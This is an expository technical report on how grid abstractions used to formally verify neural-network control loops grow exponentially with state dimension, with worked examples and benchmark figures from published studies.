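# How the size of grid abstractions grows with state dimension in control loops with neural networks

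## Turning a neural control loop into a finite model

A closed loop is a system whose controller reads the state and chooses the input that produces the next state. Thermostats and autopilots are closed loops. Engineers now also put neural networks into them, most often as a learned controller that maps the state to a control input. They then have to analyze the whole loop, not just the network, to determine whether the machine can get from some starting state in a given region to a state it must avoid, such as a pole tilted too far to recover or a car touching the one ahead.

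One family of methods divides the state space (the set of all states the system can be in) into finitely many cells, usually boxes, and builds a graph of the possible transitions between them. A safety proof for a learned system must cover states that nobody tested, and a computer can search a finite graph exhaustively. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes discrete models as necessary for making classical verification tractable, but considers it unrealistic in most cases to assume that such a model can represent the environment faithfully. Size is also a problem, because a grid with k cells on each of n axes has k^n cells (*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, 2026). Here n, the state dimension, is the number of real variables that describe the system at one moment.

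### Why nobody can check every state

For a single starting state, a finite calculation gives the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, even for the controllers Bacci and Parker studied in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose actions sometimes misfire at random. A region of starting states is harder to handle because even a small one contains infinitely many states. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two more obstacles. Nonlinear dynamics make the set of next states hard to compute and to represent, and every transition requires another query to the network.

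Even dense sampling can miss actions that a network can output in a cell. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divided the state space of a simple vehicle problem into 341,523 cells and looked for the control actions their network could output in each. They tried 100 random points per cell, about 34 million evaluations in all (this report's calculation). The sample missed one action in one cell, which a complete verification tool found. A single missed action may never matter in practice, but it leaves a gap in any proof that relies on the sample, and the gap cannot be located from the sample alone. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) likewise say in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* that good test coverage gives designers confidence but no formal guarantee.

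Time-bounded reachability, a rival method, pushes a whole set of starting states through the loop one step at a time. It handles infinitely many states at once, but the result covers only as many steps as the analyst computes. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, contrast this with discrete abstractions, which allow reasoning about executions of unlimited length. This is possible because the abstraction has finitely many cells. A search for every cell from which a bad cell is reachable only adds cells to its list, so it eventually stops. The answer for a cell then holds for every starting state in that cell and for all later time.

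### The two loops

In the first loop the engineer knows the plant (the control engineer's word for the thing under control) and a network steers it:

x' = f(x, N(x))

Here x is the current state, x' the next one, N the learned controller and f the equations of motion. A proof about this loop holds only for f, and a real machine never follows its equations exactly. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore add a bounded disturbance to the control input. In their vehicle problem, where the control takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the guarantee holds for disturbances of up to 0.25.

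In the second loop a network takes the place of the equations:

x' = N(x, a) + noise

This N is a neural dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action a. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) uses one network for each action in a finite set and adds Gaussian noise with zero mean and fixed covariance. An action can be a motor command or a switch to a different controller, with the controller and the dynamics merged into one network.

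If nothing in the first loop is random, its finite model is a plain graph. The second loop also needs probabilities on the edges, so the plain graph comes first.

### Five steps from loop to graph

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) defines a finite abstraction as a transition system on the cells of a partition of the state space. It must have an edge from cell Y to cell Y' whenever some state in Y moves to some state in Y' in one step, and it may have extra edges. A successor of Y is any cell that an edge from Y leads to.

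The construction below follows the order in Julian and Kochenderfer's algorithm. Their vehicle problem, the mountain car, serves as the example: a car with an engine too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed. The state consists of position p and velocity v, the control u is −1 (left), 0 or 1 (right), and without disturbance the update is

p' = p + v

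v' = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

1. Partition the space. With cells 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 wide in velocity, the grid that Jin and colleagues use for illustration, one cell holds the positions from 0 to 0.2 and the velocities from 0 to 0.02. Cells need not be boxes. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use polyhedra with slanted faces, and Sun and colleagues cut a robot's workspace along lines that depend on its laser beams and on the corners of the obstacles.

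2. Bound the network's output over each cell. Verification tools such as ReluVal and Reluplex prove statements about a network over a whole region of inputs. For the mountain car the analyst asks three questions per cell, one for each action: does the cell contain any point where this action gets the highest output? A "no" is a proof that the action never occurs there. For a controller with a continuous output, the tool returns a minimum and a maximum instead. Suppose that the answer for the example cell is "right only", so u = 1.

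3. Compute an over-approximation of the next states: a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. The new position lies between 0 and 0.22. Over this cell cos(3p) runs from about 0.825 to 1, so the new velocity lies between −0.001 and about 0.0194 (author's own arithmetic). The resulting box is generous, since it allows every position to go with every velocity. Julian and Kochenderfer trim theirs to a tighter polygon with two further inequalities on v' − p'.

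4. Record every cell that this set touches as a successor. The box overlaps two position intervals and two velocity intervals, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 successors, one of them the cell itself. Jin and colleagues state the general rule: if the box needs m₁ intervals on the first axis, m₂ on the second and so on, the number of successors is the product of the m's.

5. Search the graph. For a safety question the program marks every cell that contains a bad state, then every cell with a marked successor, and repeats until no new marks appear. The unmarked cells are safe. For a question about reaching a goal it searches forward. Julian and Kochenderfer started from all cells at once and watched the set of reachable cells shrink until only the hilltop, p = 0.6, remained, which proves that the car arrives from every starting state in the range.

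In step 1, the analyst should partition the state, even when the network reads a much larger input. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a taxiing aircraft controlled by a network that reads a 128-pixel image, which has far too many dimensions for a grid. The researchers trained a second network to generate the image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and connected the two networks. The combined network has four inputs: the two state variables and two more that represent differences in how the runway looks. Their guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so they also measured how close these come to real ones.

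Step 2 is unnecessary if the network is trained on cells instead of points, as Jin and colleagues do. Their network receives the borders of the current cell as input and returns one action for the whole cell, so there is no range of actions to bound. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites the same advantage for controllers defined on a finite partition. The controller must be built this way from the start, so a network already trained on exact states still needs bounds.

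### A pendulum on nine cells

A pendulum balanced upright shows what the search can and cannot settle. The following example is small enough to check by hand; its numbers are the author's own and come from no published study. Let θ be the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular velocity in radians per second, and u the torque from the learned controller. For small angles, a rod one metre long with a one-kilogram weight at its end and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the motion is roughly

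θ' = θ + 0.1ω

ω' = ω + θ + 0.1u

The pendulum counts as fallen once θ exceeds 0.3 in either direction. Dividing each axis into three intervals gives nine cells. The starting cell is at the bottom right, where the pendulum leans right and swings back towards the middle.

| | θ from −0.3 to −0.1 | θ from −0.1 to 0.1 | θ from 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω from 0.2 to 0.6 | | | |
| ω from −0.2 to 0.2 | | successor | successor |
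| ω from −0.6 to −0.2 | | successor | start, and its own successor |

Suppose a verification tool shows that the torque stays between −0.5 and 0.5 everywhere in the starting cell. The next angle then lies between 0.04 and 0.28, and the next velocity between −0.55 and 0.15. These ranges form a box that touches four cells, and no angle in it exceeds 0.3. So no state in the starting cell leads to a fall within one step. Simulation could not establish this, because it can test only finitely many of the infinitely many states in the cell.

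One successor of the starting cell is the cell directly above it, with angles up to 0.3 and velocities up to 0.2. From the upper right corner of that cell, the pole moves to 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.32 on the second step and falls. The graph therefore contains a two-step path from the starting cell to a fall, so the search marks the starting cell.

The real pendulum cannot follow that path. After one step its angle is at most 0.28 and its velocity at most 0.15, so after two steps its angle is at most 0.295. The graph lost this information because it recorded only "somewhere in the upper cell" instead of the small part of that cell the pendulum can enter. A path that exists in the finite model but not in the system is called spurious.

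### Safe in the model, safe in the system

An abstraction is sound if everything proved safe in it is also safe in the continuous system. The grid abstraction is sound because the cells containing the successive states of any real trajectory form a path in the graph. An edge links each cell to the next, since the construction recorded every cell the system could enter. So if no path in the graph reaches a bad cell, no real trajectory reaches a bad state. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer state this as behavioural inclusion, and Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for their grid of intervals.

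The argument holds only if every step errs toward including too much. The bounds on the network and the set of next states can be larger than necessary, but they must not leave out any output or state that can occur, and a cell counts as bad if any state in it is bad. The action that random sampling missed matters for the same reason, because the second line of the argument fails if even one edge is missing.

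The converse does not hold, because a path in the graph need not match any trajectory. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use the extreme case of an abstraction with only one cell, whose single edge leads back to itself. This abstraction contains every behaviour of the system but proves nothing, because the model allows any state to follow any other. A marked cell is therefore best described as "inconclusive", as Katz and colleagues stress.

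A large share of the cells in a grid can be inconclusive. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports on an analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak, who laid a 100 × 100 grid over the state space of a loop with a convolutional network running at 20 Hz. They ran 5,000 simulations per cell to find real failures and tried to prove the remaining cells safe. For 3,868 cells, 38.7% of the space, they got neither a failure nor a proof. Some of those cells may be dangerous, though some are probably safe.

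### When the next state is random

Gaussian noise can in principle carry the system anywhere, so a finite model of a noisy loop needs to record how likely each next cell is. These probabilities depend on where in the current cell the system starts. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) therefore gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability, where an ordinary Markov decision process has one exact value, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. An IMDP consists of a finite set of states (the cells), a finite set of actions, and the two bounds for every triple of cell, action and next cell. For each cell and action, the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Suppose there are two cells, A for "upright" and B for "fallen", with no way back from B, and that under some action the chance of falling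 in one step is 0.1 from the best point of A and 0.4 from the worst. The IMDP then has the interval [0.1, 0.4] on the transition from A to B and [0.6, 0.9] on the transition from A to itself. At every step, a hypothetical "adversary" picks a value from each interval so that the values sum to 1. The chance of a fall within two steps is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it always picks the worst values and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if it always picks the best (author's own arithmetic). The true probability lies between these two results.

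In their 2022 paper, Bacci and Parker prove a numerical form of soundness, in which the largest failure probability in the IMDP is an upper bound on the failure probability of the real loop. Adams and colleagues use the same kind of model for a loop with noise. In Bacci and Parker's loop, the plant is deterministic, and the randomness comes from the learned controller, which draws its action from a probability distribution that varies within a cell.

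### Four benchmarks and their variables

Most published cell counts come from a few standard problems. Several derive from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) presents a suite of such problems, with two to six state variables, for comparing verification tools.

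The pendulum is a pole fixed at one end that the controller must keep upright by applying torque. Its state is its angle and angular velocity. The mountain car's state is its position and velocity. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use a continuous-time version of the mountain car and print its gravity term with a plus sign, while Julian and Kochenderfer use a minus. The minus must be right, since with a plus gravity would push the car away from the valley floor.

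In the cart-pole problem, a pole stands on a cart, and the controller can only push the cart left or right. The state has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In adaptive cruise control, a network sets the acceleration of one car, the ego car, so that the car keeps its distance from a lead car.

| Benchmark, as named in the source | Source | State variables | n |
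|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Bacci and Parker (2020) | angle, angular velocity | 2 |
| Linear inverted pendulum | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | 4 |
| Mountain car | Julian and Kochenderfer | position, velocity | 2 |
| Cart-pole | Bacci and Parker (2020) | cart position and speed, pole angle and angular velocity | 4 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Bacci and Parker (2022) | position and speed of each car | 4 |
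| Adaptive cruise control | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | position, speed and acceleration of each car | 6 |

As the table shows, a system's name doesn't reliably indicate how many state variables it has. The "linear inverted pendulum" is a cart-pole with simplified equations and has twice as many variables as the plain pendulum. Jin and colleagues specify three cell widths for their pendulum, so it has three variables.

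The number of grid axes varies most for cruise control, because much of its state is redundant. In the four-variable version, the lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, a crash depends only on the gap between the cars, and Bacci and Parker describe the starting states by the gap and the ego car's speed. If the network also reads only the gap and the ego car's speed, those two variables determine everything that follows, and a grid needs two axes instead of four. Replacing the two positions with the gap also reduces the six-variable version to five variables. Both reductions are this report's own. A cell count for "adaptive cruise control" can therefore refer to a grid with two to six axes.

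## How many cells a grid needs

Every axis multiplies the size of the grid. If axis i covers a range of length Rᵢ and its cells have width wᵢ, the axis holds Rᵢ/wᵢ intervals, rounded up, and the grid has

N = (R₁/w₁) × (R₂/w₂) × … × (Rₙ/wₙ)

cells. In a uniform grid all cells have the same widths, though the width in metres on one axis can differ from the width in radians on another. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, let the user choose the number of intervals per axis instead of the width, which comes to the same thing. With m intervals on every axis, the product becomes

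N = m^n

If the axes have different numbers of intervals, the formula still holds with m as their geometric mean.

Halving all the widths doubles m, which multiplies the number of cells by 2^n. That is a factor of 4 for a system with two variables, 16 for four and 128 for seven. Julian and Kochenderfer warn that using smaller cells can quickly make their number explode, especially in higher dimensions.

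The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives grid sizes for 101 points (100 intervals) per axis. A two-dimensional grid has 10,201 points, a four-dimensional grid more than 10^8, and a six-dimensional grid more than 10^12. A robot arm with d joints usually has at least 2d state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, so an ordinary six-joint arm has twelve.

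The textbook covers optimal control, where the computer must also search for the best action at every point. This search multiplies the work by the number of candidate actions, which grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. A learned controller removes that factor because the network determines the action, but the factor m^n remains.

### How many dimensions a budget allows

In practice the computer limits N, and the analyst wants to know how many dimensions fit. Taking logarithms of N = m^n gives

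n = log N / log m

The table applies this to two cell budgets, using this report's own arithmetic. Peper and colleagues used 10^4 cells for the mountain car, and Jin and colleagues let their program visit at most 10^7 cells.

| Intervals per axis (m) | Dimensions for 10^4 cells | Dimensions for 10^7 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.5 |

A fractional entry means that the next whole dimension would exceed the cell budget. With 30 intervals per axis, a grid needs 810,000 cells in four dimensions and 24.3 million in five, so a budget of 10^7 cells allows at most four dimensions.

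The second budget is 1,000 times the first, which adds three dimensions at m = 10 but only one and a half at m = 100. A computer 1,000 times faster adds the same number of dimensions, if the time it needs per cell doesn't change with dimension.

For a fixed dimension n, the formula also gives the number of intervals per axis, m = N^(1/n). A grid of 10^7 cells has about 3,160 intervals per axis in two dimensions, 56 in four, 10 in seven and fewer than 4 for the robot arm's twelve variables (author's own arithmetic). If a joint angle covers a full turn, dividing it into four intervals makes each one 90 degrees wide.

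This explains how a study can reach ten dimensions with few cells. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) measured the growth on a simple linear system that the researchers could extend at will:

| State dimension | Cells | Time to compute next-state sets and build the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 1.3 s |
| 4 | 276 | 5.3 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 46 s |
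| 8 | 4,416 | 578 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 10,099 s |

The times are sums of two columns in the source. The number of cells grows by a factor of exactly 4 for every two added dimensions, so each new axis got the equivalent of two intervals, the fewest that can divide an axis. With ten intervals on each of the eight added axes, the last grid would have had 6.9 billion cells (author's own arithmetic).

Studies that fill a whole grid usually lower the resolution as the dimension rises. Peper and colleagues divided each axis into 100 intervals for the mountain car, but only 60 for a unicycle with three state variables (two position coordinates and a heading). This gave the unicycle 216,000 cells instead of a million. Building the model took 0.2 to 2.5 seconds for the car and 9 to 162 seconds for the unicycle, depending on the method for finding successors. Only the car had a neural network controller.

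Some papers also use full grids for the cart-pole, but for purposes other than safety proofs. *Easy as ABCs* (2024), a paper on learning algorithms, uses 10 intervals per variable, which gives 10^4 cells. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses 31 points along an axis and about 1.8 million states in total. Ten intervals are very coarse for the pole's angle. In *Easy as ABCs* the angle axis runs from −0.5 to 0.5 radians, so each interval is 0.1 radians wide, and only about two intervals separate an upright pole from the usual failure angle of 0.21 radians.

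### Visiting only the cells the loop can enter

Jin and colleagues' program begins with the cells that cover a small set of starting states and adds others only when a transition leads to them, rather than building the whole grid.

The program puts the starting cells in a queue. It takes out one cell at a time, finds its successors and adds those it has not seen before to the end of the queue. This is a breadth-first search, because it processes all cells one step from the start before those two steps away.

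The search ends when the queue is empty or the program has visited 10^7 cells. Spot, an existing model checker, then tests the required property on the resulting graph. These networks return one action for a whole cell, so one query per cell is enough, whatever the size of the network. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) says that Trainify, a later framework from the same group, should be efficient for the same reason.

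Jin and colleagues ran the program on a workstation with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They tried three Gym problems and a platoon of four cars that must follow each other closely without colliding, a task they adapted from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). These are the results without perturbations:

| Benchmark | n | Cell widths | Cells visited | Time | Search complete? |
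|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10^-3 | 1.1 × 10^3 | 2 s | yes |
| Mountain car | 2 | 10^-5 (position), 10^-6 (velocity) | 1.3 × 10^6 | 1,164 s | yes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10^-3 | 10^7 | 14,869 s | no, stopped at the cap |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | 10^-2 on four axes, 10^-3 on three | 10^7 | 21,562 s | no, stopped at the cap |

Jin and colleagues list three cell widths for the pendulum, although it has only two state variables. According to *Pendulum*, a page in the documentation of Gym's successor, Gymnasium, the environment reports the angle as a cosine and a sine, so the network receives three numbers instead of two.

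The two complete searches proved that the pendulum's angle never exceeds 90 degrees and that the car is always faster than 0.02 when it passes position 0.2. A separate run of almost the same length showed that the car reaches its goal, position 0.5. The program failed to prove another pendulum property, about the direction of the swing, and Jin and colleagues attribute this failure to over-approximation.

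They repeated the searches with perturbations, which represent modelling errors and conditions that differ from training. A perturbation widens the box of next states by a fixed amount in both directions, so the box touches more cells.

| Benchmark | Perturbation | Cells visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 in angular velocity | 1.2 × 10^3 | 2 s |
| Pendulum | 0.1 in angular velocity | 1.0 × 10^4 | 16 s |
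| Mountain car | 10^-5 in position | 1.7 × 10^6 | 1,555 s |
| Mountain car | 10^-4 in position | 3.9 × 10^6 | 3,717 s |
| Cart-pole | 10^-3 in every variable | 10^7 (cap) | 15,443 s |

The larger perturbation multiplies the pendulum's cell count by nine and the mountain car's by three. These perturbations are large relative to the cells. For the car, 10^-4 is ten cell widths, so each box grows by about twenty intervals along the position axis. The total count grows much less, presumably because neighbouring boxes overlap and the program counts each cell only once. The cart-pole run doesn't show how the count grows, because both searches stopped at the same number.

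Running time rises almost in proportion to the number of cells. The program handled between 1,050 and 1,120 mountain car cells per second in all three runs. The rate was about 670 per second for the cart-pole and about 460 for the platoon (author's own arithmetic), so each cell also takes longer to process when the system has more variables.

### A thousandfold difference between two-variable systems

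The search visited about 1,200 times as many cells for the mountain car as for the pendulum, although both systems have two variables. The main reason is the cell width. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* gives a position range from −1.2 to 0.6 and a velocity range from −0.07 to 0.07. If both cell widths had been 10^-3, as for the pendulum, the whole grid would have had 1,800 × 140 = 252,000 cells (this report's calculation), a fifth of the number the search visited.

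The number of cells also depends on how far the system moves, since a longer path passes through more cells at any cell width. The pendulum starts within a hundredth of a radian of upright and only has to stay up, while the car has to rock through the valley and climb out of it.

Jin and colleagues chose the cell widths by how well the networks learned. They trained every controller with fine, intermediate and coarse cells. The pendulum controller earned about the same reward with all three, but the mountain car and cart-pole controllers did better with finer cells. They advise starting with coarse cells and refining them until the reward matches that of a network trained on exact states. The mountain car's extreme widths were therefore chosen for training, and they don't show that a proof about the car requires cells this small.

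Results from Peper and colleagues suggest that the problem doesn't need cells as narrow as those of Jin and colleagues. Peper's cells were 1,800 times as wide in position and 1,400 times as wide in velocity, yet the team could still prove, for a differently trained network, that the car reaches the goal from most starting cells. Published grids for this problem range from 10,000 cells to the 25 billion that Jin and colleagues' widths imply, with Julian and Kochenderfer's 341,523 in between. These grids all cover the same two dimensions, so comparisons of cell counts across studies should consider cell width before dimension.

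### A small share of the grid

The first formula gives the figure of 25 billion cells. The position axis has 1.8 / 10^-5 = 180,000 intervals and the velocity axis has 0.14 / 10^-6 = 140,000, which makes 2.5 × 10^10 cells. By the formula for n, 10^7 cells are enough for only 1.3 dimensions at this resolution. The search still finished because it visited only 1.3 million cells, about 0.005% of the grid. At the same speed, visiting the whole grid would have taken roughly 260 days instead of 19 minutes (author's own arithmetic).

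Jin and colleagues use a fine grid, but their proof covers very few starting states. Their car starts at rest between −0.5001 and −0.5, an interval of ten cells. Gymnasium draws the starting position from −0.6 to −0.4, an interval 2,000 times as long. Their pendulum's starting set is 0.01 wide in both angle and angular velocity. Gymnasium allows any angle and angular velocities between −1 and 1, an area about 126,000 times as large. Peper and colleagues treat every cell of their much coarser grid as a possible start.

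Enlarging the starting set becomes harder with more variables, because the set is itself a grid whose cell count grows exponentially with the number of variables. For the cart-pole, Jin and colleagues chose a box 0.01 wide in each of the four variables, which contains 10^4 cells with cells 10^-3 wide. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* starts every variable between −0.05 and 0.05, a box ten times as wide on each axis that contains 100^4 = 10^8 cells. The program would have reached its cap after adding a tenth of those cells, before computing any transitions (author's own arithmetic).

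### Two searches that hit the cap

In the results of Jin and colleagues, the cart-pole and the platoon have a tick under "Verified" and a cross under "All". The tick means that the program found no violation among the 10^7 cells it visited, and the text calls the property partially verified. This doesn't prove that the controller is safe, because a safety proof must cover every cell that the loop can enter. In both cases the search stopped before the program had computed the successors of every cell in the queue, so a cell that the search never reached could still contain a violation.

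An unfinished breadth-first search can still rule out failure within k steps, provided it has dealt with every cell up to k steps from the start. Jin and colleagues don't say how large k was for the cart-pole, which in Gymnasium has to balance for up to 500 steps.

For the platoon, k was probably zero. The starting set is 0.1 wide on the four axes with cell width 10^-2 and 0.01 wide on the three axes with cell width 10^-3, so it spans ten cells on each of the seven axes, or 10^7 cells in total, which is exactly the cap (author's own arithmetic). If the cell widths are those used for training, the program either visited only the starting cells or missed some of them, and its six hours of computing showed little more than that the cars don't collide at the start.

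The cart-pole property also seems to contain a misprint. The main text limits the angle to 2.4 and the displacement to π/15. These limits are swapped, since Gymnasium ends an episode when the cart moves more than 2.4 from the centre or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (π/15 radians). The appendix gives them correctly. If the program had used the main text's limits, it would have counted a pole 137 degrees from upright as safe.

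The appendix also reports cart-pole searches that did finish. These searches had a cap of 10^6 cells, and the researchers trained a new network for each set of widths. They tested the standard angle limit of π/15 (about 0.209 radians) and a slightly looser limit of 0.22 radians.

| Width: position, velocity, angle, angular velocity | Cells visited | Limit π/15 | Limit 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2, 10^-2, 10^-3, 10^-2 | 4.5 × 10^5 | violation found | violation found |
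| 10^-3, 10^-2, 10^-3, 10^-2 | 5.1 × 10^5 | violation found | proved |
| 10^-3, 10^-3, 10^-3, 10^-2 | 3.5 × 10^5 | violation found | proved |
| 10^-3, 10^-3, 10^-3, 10^-3 | 10^6 (cap) | undecided | undecided |

A violation here is a path in the finite model and may be spurious. The two proofs took 793 and 456 seconds, so this method can handle four dimensions when the starting set is tiny and the limit is slightly loose. The third row is surprising because the search visited fewer cells even though the velocity axis was ten times finer. Finer cells give tighter boxes, which may have kept the search from spreading, but the new network may also have moved the cart less. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

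### Filling the cart-pole grid

To prove a property for every starting state of the cart-pole, the program would have to fill the whole grid. The rules of the problem set the limits on position and angle, but Gymnasium sets no limits on the two velocities, so the analyst has to choose some. The following calculation uses the ranges in *Easy as ABCs* and the width of 10^-3 that Jin and colleagues chose. The counts and times are this report's own arithmetic.

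| Variable | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −2.4 to 2.4 | 4,800 |
| Cart velocity | −3 to 3 | 6,000 |
| Pole angle | −π/15 to π/15 | 419 |
| Pole angular velocity | −2 to 2 | 4,000 |

The product is 4.8 × 10^13 cells. The capped search visited 10^7 of these, or one in 4.8 million. At 670 cells per second, searching the full grid would take about 2,300 years. Even at one bit per cell, recording which cells the program has visited would take 6 terabytes, almost fifty times the workstation's memory.

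The result depends on the chosen velocity ranges, but halving both still leaves 570 years. A faster program helps more. With their quickest method, Peper and colleagues built the mountain car model at about 56,000 cells per second. At that rate, the cart-pole grid would take 27 years, if a cell with four variables takes no longer to process than one with two.

Widening the cells reduces their number most, because the count is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the width. At a width of 10^-2, the grid has 4.8 billion cells and takes 84 days at 670 cells per second. At 0.1, it has 576,000 cells and takes a quarter of an hour, but the angle axis has only five intervals. To stay within 10^7 cells, all four widths would have to be about 0.047, which gives the angle axis nine intervals.

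## Why coarse cells fail to prove safety

With nine intervals for the pole's angle, the cart-pole grid would fit into 10^7 cells, but a graph this coarse would probably prove very little. As in the nine-cell pendulum example, the graph discards the system's position inside its cell at every step, and the error builds up.

### A car that brakes and still crashes

In a simple cruise control example, the lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, the ego car gains or loses 1 metre per second every second, and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds. These values come from *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021). Suppose that the controller always brakes, and that each cell spans 1 metre of the gap between the cars and 1 metre per second of the ego car's speed. The cell widths and the results below are this report's own.

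If the real car starts in the cell with gaps from 9 to 10 metres and speeds from 28 to 29 metres per second, it slows by 0.1 metres per second at each step, so the gap stops shrinking within ten steps. By then the gap has shrunk by at most 0.55 metres, so it never falls below 8.45 metres.

The graph still contains a path to a collision. A car 9 metres behind at a speed of 29 is 8.9 metres behind one step later, at a speed of 28.9. The new gap lies in the next gap cell, but the new speed lies in the same speed cell. The graph therefore has an edge to the cell with gaps from 8 to 9 metres and the same range of speeds. The same argument gives an edge from there to gaps from 7 to 8 metres, and so on. After ten steps, or one second, the path reaches a collision.

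The path is spurious because no single car can make all ten moves. After the first move, the car is near the top of its new gap cell, but the second move is possible only from the bottom of that cell.

Narrowing only the gap cells delays the false crash but does not remove it. With gap cells 0.1 metres wide, the path to the crash takes about 90 steps. The speed cells must be narrower than the 0.1 metres per second that the car loses in one step, so that every braking step leads to a lower speed cell. With speed cells of 0.05 metres per second and gap cells of 0.4 metres, the path reaches zero speed after at most 20 steps and 8 metres, and the proof succeeds. That grid has 50 times as many cells, even though the controller only brakes.

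### How fast the tracked set grows

To express the same effect as a formula, start from one cell and let w(k) be the width of the set of cells that the graph allows after k steps. Scale the variables so that cells have the same width h on every axis. The Lipschitz constant L of the loop is the smallest number such that any two states at distance d are at most L × d apart one step later. Distance here means the largest difference in any one variable, because the states within a given distance of a point then form a box.

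One step stretches the tracked set by a factor of at most L. The stretched set can stick out into a new cell at each end, and the abstraction then includes the rest of that cell. This adds up to h at either end:

w(k+1) = L w(k) + 2h

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes a construction of this kind, which uses L to enclose the next states of a cell in a cube around the next state of the cell's centre. If cells may overlap, fewer may be needed. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) compares a kind of abstraction that needs only enough cells to cover the set with one that needs every cell that intersects it. The two requirements are the same on an ordinary grid without overlaps.

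Starting from w(0) = h, the solution for L ≠ 1 is

w(k) = L^k h + 2h (L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

The first term is the real spread of the states, and the second is the accumulated rounding. For L = 1.2 and ten steps, L^10 is about 6.2, so the first term is 6.2h and the second is 51.9h. Rounding therefore makes the tracked set about 58h wide instead of 6.2h. The table gives the same calculation for other values of L (all figures are the author's own arithmetic).

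| L | Width after 10 steps without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35h | 13h |
| 1 | h | 21h |
| 1.2 | 6.2h | 58h |
| 1.5 | 58h | 284h |

The formula gives an upper bound, because rounding rarely adds a full 2h. Counted in whole cells, the worst case for L = 1.2 is 43, and the average is about 32 if the ends of the set fall at random places within cells.

To shrink the tracked set to the width it would have without rounding, the analyst needs cells 58/6.2 ≈ 9.4 times as narrow. Each axis then has 9.4 times as many intervals, so a grid over n state variables has 9.4^n times as many cells. That is 88 times as many for two variables, about 7,800 times for four and 680,000 times for six.

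If L is below 1, the width levels off at 2h/(1 − L), and a proof for unlimited time is possible with a fine enough grid. If L is above 1, the width given by the formula grows without limit, and a proof for unlimited time needs something more precise than a single constant. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) replaces L with a growth bound, a function that limits how far apart the states of a cell can move. Its abstraction also becomes more accurate as the cells get smaller.

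The network contributes to *L*. If the next state changes by at most *a* per unit of change in the current state and by at most *b* per unit of change in the control, and the network has Lipschitz constant *c*, then *L* is at most *a* + *bc*. A controller that reacts sharply to small changes can therefore need smaller cells than a gentle one, even if both keep the system safe.

### Boxes that grow while the system settles

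A loop can be stable even when L > 1. In the small-angle pendulum from the first section, θ' = θ + 0.1ω and ω' = ω + θ + 0.1u. If the controller applies the torque u = −20θ − 10ω, the second equation becomes ω' = −θ, and the pendulum returns to upright from any starting state where the equations apply.

If a box of states starts with the same numerical width in θ and ω, the real range of angles shrinks to 0.39 times its original width after ten steps. If the analyst draws a new box around the set after every step, the computed range instead grows to 2.4 times the original width (author's own arithmetic). Each new box includes corners outside the real set, and the next step carries those corners further out. None of this growth comes from rounding to cells, because the calculation uses no grid.

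*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) calls this accumulation the wrapping effect and describes it as more pronounced when the loop includes a neural network. The network's output bounds are looser over a large set than over a small one. Loose bounds enlarge the next set, which makes the next bounds even looser.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) measures this feedback for Polar, a tool that replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error interval. Between the third and fourth steps, the error interval for the network widened from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the interval for the dynamics widened only from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Most of the overestimation therefore came from the network.

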